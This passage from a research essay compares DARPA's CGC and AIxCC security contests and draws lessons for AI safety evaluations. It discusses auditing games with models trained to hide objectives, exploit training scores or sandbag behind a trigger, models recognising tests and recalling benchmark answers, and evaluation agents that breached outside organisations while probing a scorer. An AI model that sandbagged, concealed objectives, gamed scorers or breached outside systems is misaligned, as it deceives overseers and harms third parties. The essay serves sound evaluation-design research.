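DARPA put the average cost per competition task at about $152 and compared it with bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws and which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. Fisher described the $152 as the cost per successful task. Zhang and colleagues' spending figures are less favourable.

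| Team | Cloud computing | Language models | Total | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $73,900 | $29,400 | $103,300 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | $18,500 | $21,100 | $39,600 | 219.4 |
| Theori | $20,300 | $11,500 | $31,800 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | $63,200 | $12,200 | $75,400 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | $54,900 | $2,900 | $57,800 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $38,700 | $1,100 | $39,800 | 105.0 |
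| Lacrosse | $7,100 | $600 | $7,800 | 9.6 |

The seven teams used about $355,000 in total. That averages about $960 per system for each of the 53 tasks, including the five without harnesses. It also averages about $4,500 for each of the 79 distinct flaws they found, planted and real, although much of the money paid for several systems to find the same flaws. DARPA's announcement does not define a task, so DARPA probably divided by a different number. None of these figures includes two years of engineers' salaries.

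Several systems stopped working partway through the final, so low spending did not always mean efficiency. Costs were more encouraging in Chin and colleagues' later trial, where model fees came to at most $400 for the 10 bugs if each of the eight projects took one run. But the same researchers report that a single system's run can cost more than $1,000 an hour without a spending limit.

The infrastructure was a bigger obstacle than the fees. Team Atlanta's original system needed over 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of cloud storage, and it requested more machines from Microsoft's cloud while running. Chin and colleagues found that each of the seven teams had built its own services for common tasks such as tracking model spending and testing patches. Nobody could combine one system's fuzzer with another's repair component without rebuilding one of them.

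Some systems were more accessible than Chin and colleagues' phrase "largely unusable" suggests. By their own account, Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain released versions that could run on a single machine, and Shellphish published a guide to local installation. Michael Brown of Trail of Bits said on DARPA's podcast that the company's laptop version was available to anyone. Chin and colleagues had some reason to stress the difficulty because they were presenting an alternative. Still, a program that installs on a laptop may be hard to use on an unfamiliar project.

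OSS-CRS and the new version of FuzzingBrain still need harnesses. Both work on projects in the OSS-Fuzz format, which most software doesn't use. ARPA-H joined the contest partly because hospitals use a wide variety of devices, and the software inside a medical device is unlikely to come with an OSS-Fuzz harness.

Maintainers' time may be the hardest limit to remove. Chin and colleagues report that curl, one of the projects in the final, closed its bug bounty programme after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers. The maintainers of FFmpeg, a video tool, criticised Google for reporting valid bugs without patches. In principle, AIxCC's emphasis on proving that bugs exist and repairing them addresses both problems.

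A wrong patch may waste more time than no patch. Diecks reports that the OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 AI-generated patches by hand and found 20 to 40 percent semantically incorrect, even though they had passed every automatic check. This is close to the rejection rates in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with two repair agents. Pooling patches from several systems and selecting the most promising one matched or beat the best single system, but did not eliminate incorrect patches.

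OpenSSF and OSTIF plan to have people check reports and patches before maintainers see them. This spares the maintainers that work, but the reviewers' workload grows with the number of findings.

### Does realism explain the better record?

AIxCC carried over much better than the CGC, judged by the flaws found in ordinary software. About a year after the final, three teams had reported 109 flaws, and maintainers had confirmed at least 60 of them. After the CGC, ForAllSecure sold Mayhem to the Pentagon, but the clearest public trial of a CGC system on a named project, Cyberdyne's audit of zlib, found no memory errors. A natural explanation for the difference is that AIxCC used real code.

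The comparison favours AIxCC partly because its teams tested open-source software and reported publicly, while customers may have kept Mayhem's findings secret. A count of flaws also leaves out the CGC's contribution to angr.

Because the AI Cyber Challenge used real code, systems could find real flaws during the contest, whereas an unintended flaw in a contest on DECREE affected nobody. Tyler Nighswander of Theori said on DARPA's podcast that the most exciting surprise for his team was finding security bugs in the practice challenges that the original projects did not know about.

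Realism probably also made the systems easier to use outside the competition. AIxCC's tasks used the OSS-Fuzz format, so a team could run its system on other OSS-Fuzz projects without building a new interface. Chin and colleagues needed between one and a little over four person-days to connect each part of the winning system to their framework. After the CGC, by contrast, Trail of Bits thought it quicker to rebuild Linux programs for DECREE than to adapt Cyberdyne to Linux.

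The person-day figures exclude the work of building the framework. Chin and colleagues also found that assumptions from the contest, such as which tool versions were installed, often failed on other projects. Still, this is the best evidence that realistic conditions helped, because it concerns the work of moving the systems to other projects rather than the skill of the models inside them.

Language models are the main alternative explanation for the number of flaws found. Fisher recalled that competitors were sceptical of AI at first and expected traditional program analysis to win, but Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the finalists' advantage over plain fuzzing to the models. No CGC team had comparable models, and the models kept improving after the AIxCC final. A team that rebuilt its system in 2026 would probably have found more flaws than it did in 2025 even if it had learned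 nothing from the contest.

Systems that never entered AIxCC also found real flaws, as GPT-5 did in the CyberGym experiments. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes Wang and Zhou's system, which reported 104 zero-days in published Android apps and wrote a working proof for each. The system validated these findings itself, so they are weaker evidence than flaws that maintainers have confirmed. Still, the two cases together make it unlikely that models needed a realistic contest before they could find flaws in ordinary software.

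Mayhem is a counterexample, since it found thousands of bugs in Debian before the CGC without language models or a realistic contest. The 42-b3yond-6ug system is a less clear case. In the final it relied mainly on conventional fuzzing and program analysis and used models only for supporting tasks such as writing sample inputs. Its team has since reported 22 flaws, but the system may now use models more heavily.

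The contests also differed in several ways unrelated to whether flaws were planted or accidental. AIxCC supplied source code, which people and language models can read more easily than the CGC's compiled programs. DARPA could have supplied either form of code in a realistic or an artificial contest. Google launched OSS-Fuzz only after the CGC had ended, so the CGC's teams had no comparable collection of projects in a common format to turn to afterwards.

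AIxCC also required every finalist to release its code, so one group could combine the bug-finding parts of all seven systems in a single framework, and a foundation could take over maintaining it. Mayhem, by contrast, had remained a commercial product. A contest that uses a simplified environment could have the same rule.

Some of the finalists also had nine years to learn from the CGC, including Nighswander, who was on the team that won it. Their experience with DECREE may have helped them in AIxCC, in which case part of AIxCC's apparent success is due to the CGC.

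The evidence is consistent with a limited role for realism. Realism probably made it easier to apply the contest systems to other open-source projects, while the models account for much of the increase in what the systems could find. Chin and colleagues reported flaws only from the winning system, so their trial does not show what a plain fuzzer or a general-purpose coding agent would have found in the same eight projects with the same budget. Running all three side by side would separate the value of the contest systems from the value of the models. Isolating the effect of realism would take another experiment, in which two teams use the same models, one develops its system on artificial programs and the other on real ones, and both then test their systems on projects neither has seen.

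## How much realism a safety challenge can afford

Anyone who designs an AI safety competition has to choose how realistic to make it, as DARPA did twice. Entrants might build tools that search a language model for hidden behaviours, or enter models that have to finish a job without causing harm. In both cases the organisers need a target (the model or software that entrants work on) and a way to mark the results.

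### Four kinds of target

The organisers can write the target themselves, as DARPA did for the CGC. They can plant faults in a real system, as in most of AIxCC. They can bring back a fault that someone has already found and repaired, as Magma and CyberGym do. Or they can use a live system that people rely on and whose faults nobody has listed, as the AIxCC finalists did when they searched other open-source projects after the contest.

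Tests of AI can use the same four kinds of target. A purpose-built target might be a simulated office with invented e-mails, in which a model has to handle a request. Researchers can plant a fault in a real model by training it to misbehave in a particular way. Past faults usually come from the public history of software projects, and the model has to fix a fault that a programmer already fixed. A live target could be a chatbot that the public is using.

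| | Purpose-built | Real, planted faults | Real, past faults | Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | Nearly complete, apart from authors' accidents | Complete only for the planted faults | Usually one known fault per task | None |
| Oracle error | Low for faults, higher for repairs | Low for planted faults, higher for repairs and unplanted faults | Often high, because the tests fit one particular repair | Depends on whether the owners answer and agree |
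| Cost | High before the contest, low after | High before, moderate after | Low to collect, high to check | Low to set up, high for every report |
| Repeatability | High | High for the target, lower for large entrants | High until the answers spread | Low, because the target keeps changing |
| Contamination | Low until publication | Low for the faults, though the rest of the code is public | High | Low for unknown faults |
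| Risk to outsiders | Lowest | Low if the isolation holds | Low once users have updated | Highest |

These ratings are rough, and careless organisers could do worse in any column. It is also hard to make a test both repeatable and free of contamination, because other researchers can repeat it only if the organisers publish it, and the answers may then enter the training data of the next models. The CGC's programs could serve as a shared test set after the contest because fuzzers do not learn from published answers. A published safety test for language models probably has a shorter useful life because the models can learn its answers.

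A security contest can harm outsiders in two ways. A system under test can attack something outside the contest, or the contest can uncover a real flaw that attackers use before the maintainers fix it. Neither was likely on DECREE, whose programs nobody used outside the contest.

### Marking the same fifty reports

Unplanted faults make a contest harder to score. Suppose a system examines a real project and reports 40 of the planted faults and 10 others, each with an input that crashes the program. The organisers want to know the system's precision, the share of its reports that are correct.

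A judge who accepts only faults in the answer key counts 40 of the 50, or 80 percent, while one who accepts every reproducible failure counts all 50. The organisers send the 10 unplanted faults to the project's maintainers, who accept seven and reject three, perhaps because those crashes happen only in situations the documentation warns about. The true figure is therefore 47 of 50, or 94 percent.

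Here the answer key is wrong by 14 percentage points and the reproduction test by 6, but that depends on the maintainers. If a system reports *P* planted and *U* unplanted faults, and the maintainers accept a share *a* of the unplanted ones, then:

precision = (*P* + *aU*) / (*P* + *U*)

The answer key's figure is too low by *aU*/(*P* + *U*), and the reproduction test's is too high by (1 − *a*)*U*/(*P* + *U*). The errors are equal when the maintainers accept half. The reproduction test is closer at the rate of about two-thirds that Fuzzing Brain and Team Atlanta achieved after AIxCC. The answer key would be slightly closer at the 43 percent that Schloegel and colleagues found for fuzzing papers.

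The scoring method also affects what entrants build. Under the answer key, a system that reports only the 40 planted faults gets 100 percent and beats one that also reports seven real flaws not in the key. Under the reproduction test, a system loses nothing by adding dozens of trivial crashes. AIxCC scored only one proof per flaw, which stopped entrants from padding their results with duplicates but not with trivial flaws.

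Even the 94 percent figure holds only if the maintainers would have accepted all 40 planted faults, and nobody asked them. Organisers could ask each project in advance for its threat model, a statement of which attacks the project tries to withstand. Woeste reports that developers are already working on agents that check findings against threat models and documentation before reporting them. A referee could use the same check, though its accuracy would depend on the quality of those documents.

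### Faulty tests in coding benchmarks

Grading errors can become large in benchmarks built from real repositories. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. Two sets of tests that the model never sees then check the result. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while the other checks that the rest of the program still works. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

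OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of that reviewed set. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one original repair had added a function called `get_annotation`. The report did not mention that name but the tests used it, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In a further 18.8 percent, the tests checked for something the description left out. For example, one original change had fixed three problems, but the model was told about only one.

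About 82 problems, or 16 percent of the set, were faulty. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, and many of the roughly 19 percent of problems still unsolved may have been close to impossible. Because OpenAI audited only problems that its model tended to fail, it was likely to find tests that reject correct repairs and unlikely to find tests that accept wrong ones. In AIxCC, the main trouble with patches was that wrong ones were accepted.

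OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it later in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 percent of the full set. Engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. The engineers were also more than twice as likely as the agents to report tests that let incomplete repairs pass.

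OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. On that estimate, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70 percent. A model that scored 80.3 percent must also have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests or prior knowledge of the answers could explain some of those passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes. AIxCC had banned the similar shortcut of comparing a challenge with the project's public code.

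*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, estimated that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks are unsolvable. That estimate leaves out tests that are too lenient, so it is consistent with OpenAI's higher figure. OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks measure, so it has an interest in blaming the tests for failures. But it published examples that others can check, and its second audit also counted errors that raise the models' scores.

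OpenAI explains that people wrote the original reports and tests for one another, often during long discussions. A programmer who adds a test with a repair wants to check that repair and has no reason to allow for other correct ones. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write purpose-built benchmarks, which is closer to the CGC's approach. AIxCC avoided part of the problem of tests rejecting correct repairs because its main test was whether the program still crashed, which does not depend on function names.

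### Models with planted behaviours

The closest AI counterpart to AIxCC's planted flaws is an auditing game, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden fault and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with a model it had trained to exploit weaknesses in its training scores and conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the hidden objective.

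People cannot repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so researchers began to replace human auditors with AI agents. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that held hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked with other researchers on a game about sandbagging, which means hiding an ability by doing badly on tests. False alarms also counted in this game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on certain tests unless the input contained a hidden trigger. The other three were honest, but two of these had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might look suspicious. The red team had to prove that a planted fault was real by showing that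 the model scored at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when it received the trigger.

The auditors had 160 person-hours to decide which of five models were sandbagging, and they judged one correctly. They recommended deploying only one model, which was one of the two sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they judged two of the five correctly, one fewer than if they had called every model honest.

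One team of auditors and a handful of models cannot give a reliable detection rate. The auditors at first suspected all three honest models, which could not have happened in a game with only faulty ones. The red team's effort also affected the results. In an earlier trial with simpler models, the auditors' methods mostly worked, though they missed one sandbagger. As in the two DARPA contests, the people who planted the faults also set the difficulty.

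*AuditBench* provides a larger test set of 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret preference for one country's interests, in copies of the same model. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times per set of tools and submitted ten guesses each time, and a language model judged whether any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0 percent when it also had the best additional tool, which gives the investigated model many varied pieces of text to continue.

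The gain depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Some models had learned it from documents that describe it, and on these the best tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs. On models that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 did worse than chat. A designer who tested only the document-trained models would have picked a tool that barely helps on the others. The dictionary that made AFL look so strong on LAVA's injected flaws had misled people in much the same way.

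Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with narrowly trained behaviours and found traces of the training in their internal activity, even on unrelated text. An agent that could read these traces identified the training objectives far better than one that could only question the models. The paper concludes that such models are of limited use as realistic case studies and recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into their training.

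Real models have unplanted faults as well. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove their base model's existing quirks, so an agent could report a genuine problem and get no credit for it. Allowing ten guesses makes this less likely, but nine wrong guesses carry no penalty, so the benchmark does not measure precision.

A model's admission of a fault is weak evidence that the fault exists. One tool in *AuditBench* changed the models' internal activity to make them more honest, and the models then often admitted to faults they did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 percent. A crashing input can prove that software has a bug, but an auditor has no equally simple proof that a model has a hidden objective.

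### Models that recognise a test

An ordinary program can't adjust its behaviour to a contest unless someone has built that in, but a language model might behave differently because something in its input suggests a test. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

Taylor and colleagues cite research from 2024 and 2025 in which leading models recognised evaluations and behaved differently in them. In their own game, a small cue was enough to change a model's behaviour. One of the sandbagging models did badly on hacking exercises only when the test presented its tools in the usual layout. The researchers had trained it to do this, so the result shows that such behaviour is possible, not how common it is.

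OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found naturally occurring evidence that models remembered parts of the benchmark. GPT-5 questioned three models from different developers about it, with 15 turns per problem. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem statement. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's identifier. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one task, it recalled roughly which release of the software had introduced the feature and wrote, "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

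The audit shows that these models knew particular tasks, but it did not measure how often they act differently because they expect a test. The effect also varies between benchmarks, since Wang and colleagues found no significant advantage on older vulnerabilities in CyberGym. Still, the audit gives reason to doubt that realistic material solves the problem, because the models knew the SWE-bench tasks as a result of their coming from real, public software. To avoid recognition, a designer needs plausible new material, which is expensive because someone has to write it.

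### Evaluations that reach outside systems

Realistic conditions can also bring a capable model into contact with systems unrelated to the test. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The same month, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

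The CGC's organisers looked for attacks on their referee and found none. Designers today have more reason to expect such attacks, and have to protect the oracle as well as the outside world. An incident can also stop the measurements, as when Anthropic halted its external cybersecurity evaluations after one.

A contest can still use real targets. AIxCC's systems analysed real code on machines with almost no internet access, so the organisers could use a realistic target without realistic connections. DARPA could also fall back on DECREE's incompatibility with other software. A contest on real software lacks that safeguard, so its organisers have to test the isolation, ideally before they let a capable model into it.

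### The case for simple environments

In a simple environment, the organisers can say what a score measures. DARPA's rules for the CGC listed the skills it wanted to assess, including analysing programs, patching them and keeping a service running. On DECREE, the referee could test each skill on every program under the same conditions. AIxCC's final scores are harder to interpret because they depended so much on which systems stayed running. Simple targets also cost less to run, which lets smaller teams take part. Zhang and colleagues estimate that AIxCC's teams had budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, and they suggest a separate track with limited resources for small teams.

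Errors in marking matter more when someone acts on the result. OpenAI uses its evaluations to help decide whether and how to release a model, and a faulty test could make a dangerous model look safe. On this view, organisers should accept an artificial task if it gives a result they can trust.

But organisers can mark every entry correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. In *AuditBench*, the usefulness of the tools changed completely with the way a behaviour was planted, even though the answer key stayed the same. Similarly, a contest on DECREE could not show whether a system could handle files. This objection is persuasive when the question is whether a particular model is safe to release. It is weaker when the aim is to compare search methods, since researchers can then vary the artificial targets and see whether one method keeps its lead.

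### The case for realistic environments

Supporters of realism can point out that AIxCC's systems found real flaws during the contest, and that three of the teams later reported 109 more. They can also argue that the interruptions that spoiled the scores were worth measuring, because buyers need to know whether a safety tool that works well in the laboratory will stop protecting them after three days.

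Organisers may learn that an entrant failed without learning why. Because AIxCC's logs had gaps, Zhang and colleagues recommend that future organisers record intermediate results and decisions for later analysis. Scoring errors can also go unnoticed for a long time. Experts had reviewed SWE-bench Verified, and developers relied on it for about a year and a half before OpenAI abandoned it.

More checking would deal with much of this objection, but it takes money and skilled people. How realistic organisers can make a challenge therefore depends largely on how many results they can check by hand, and how soon.

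### Mixed designs

Organisers can combine features of both approaches. AIxCC's organisers ran internal trials from January to March 2025, then held three practice rounds, each with more challenges and a larger budget than the last. Zhang and colleagues report that these rounds let both sides correct faults that would have caused failures in the final. Taylor and colleagues also ran a smaller trial game to test whether information was leaking between the red team and the auditors.

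Rehearsals are worthwhile because a mistake in the referee affects every entrant. Several AIxCC systems still broke down in the scored round despite rehearsals, however, and a short rehearsal cannot reveal a fault that appears only after many hours, as Mayhem's may have done. At least one rehearsal should last as long as the contest and use different material, so that entrants cannot tune their systems to the contest material.

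Zhang and colleagues also recommend that the organisers enter a simple system of their own as a baseline. In their experiment, two simple repair agents between them correctly repaired 36 of the 63 planted flaws. The finalists together repaired 43, including 16 that the agents missed, but failed to repair nine that the agents had repaired. The comparison is uneven because the agents had the advantage of receiving a crashing input for each flaw. A baseline that competed under the same rules would avoid this problem.

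*AuditBench* also supports including a baseline. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent succeeded in 30.9 percent of runs with a tool that gave it summaries of conversations from an automated auditor, compared with 35.5 percent with ordinary chat. Without the second figure, the tool might have looked useful. It did help with certain behaviours, including a tendency to defer to users, which the agent found in 41 of 64 runs with the tool and 17 without it.

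In AIxCC, tasks without planted faults let systems look for zero-days. Such tasks can also be used to measure false alarms, as the honest models were in the sandbagging game. But it is hard to confirm that a target has no faults. Taylor and colleagues dropped a hacking test for two of their honest models because training had lowered the models' scores by about ten points, and they could not rule out that the models had learned to underperform. Real software may also contain faults that nobody planted, so a report on a task without planted faults can't automatically count as a false alarm.

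Tasks with nothing to find must look like the others. In AIxCC, an unusually large code change was a sign that it contained no planted flaw. In the sandbagging game, the red team gave an honest model and a sandbagging model the same odd habits so that the habits would not reveal which one was sandbagging.

Human review of a random sample can correct the automatic marking in less time than a full review. Suppose the earlier example had 5,000 reports instead of 50, and 1,000 of them were unplanted. If reviewers examine a random 100 of the unplanted reports and accept 70, the acceptance rate is 70 percent, give or take about 9 points. Because unplanted reports make up only a fifth of the total, the estimate of precision is 94 percent, give or take about 2 points. Reviewers took 45 minutes per patch when checking the two repair agents' work. At that rate, the sample takes 75 hours, and reviewing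 all 1,000 unplanted reports would take 750.

The sample is much less useful for ranking entrants. If seven teams share it equally, each team has about 14 reviewed reports, and the margin of error on each team's precision grows to about 5 points. Trail of Bits and Theori finished AIxCC about 4 percent apart, and their prizes differed by $1.5 million. Organisers could review a sample from every team, then review every doubtful report from teams whose scores are that close.

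This works for patches and crashes because a skilled reviewer can usually tell whether they are right. Hidden behaviours in a model are harder to judge. The auditors in the sandbagging game had weeks of working time and still misjudged most of the models, so a panel of people would be unreliable at judging an unplanted objective. Organisers therefore still depend on planted examples to check entrants' answers about hidden behaviours, even though planted examples may be easier to find than real ones.
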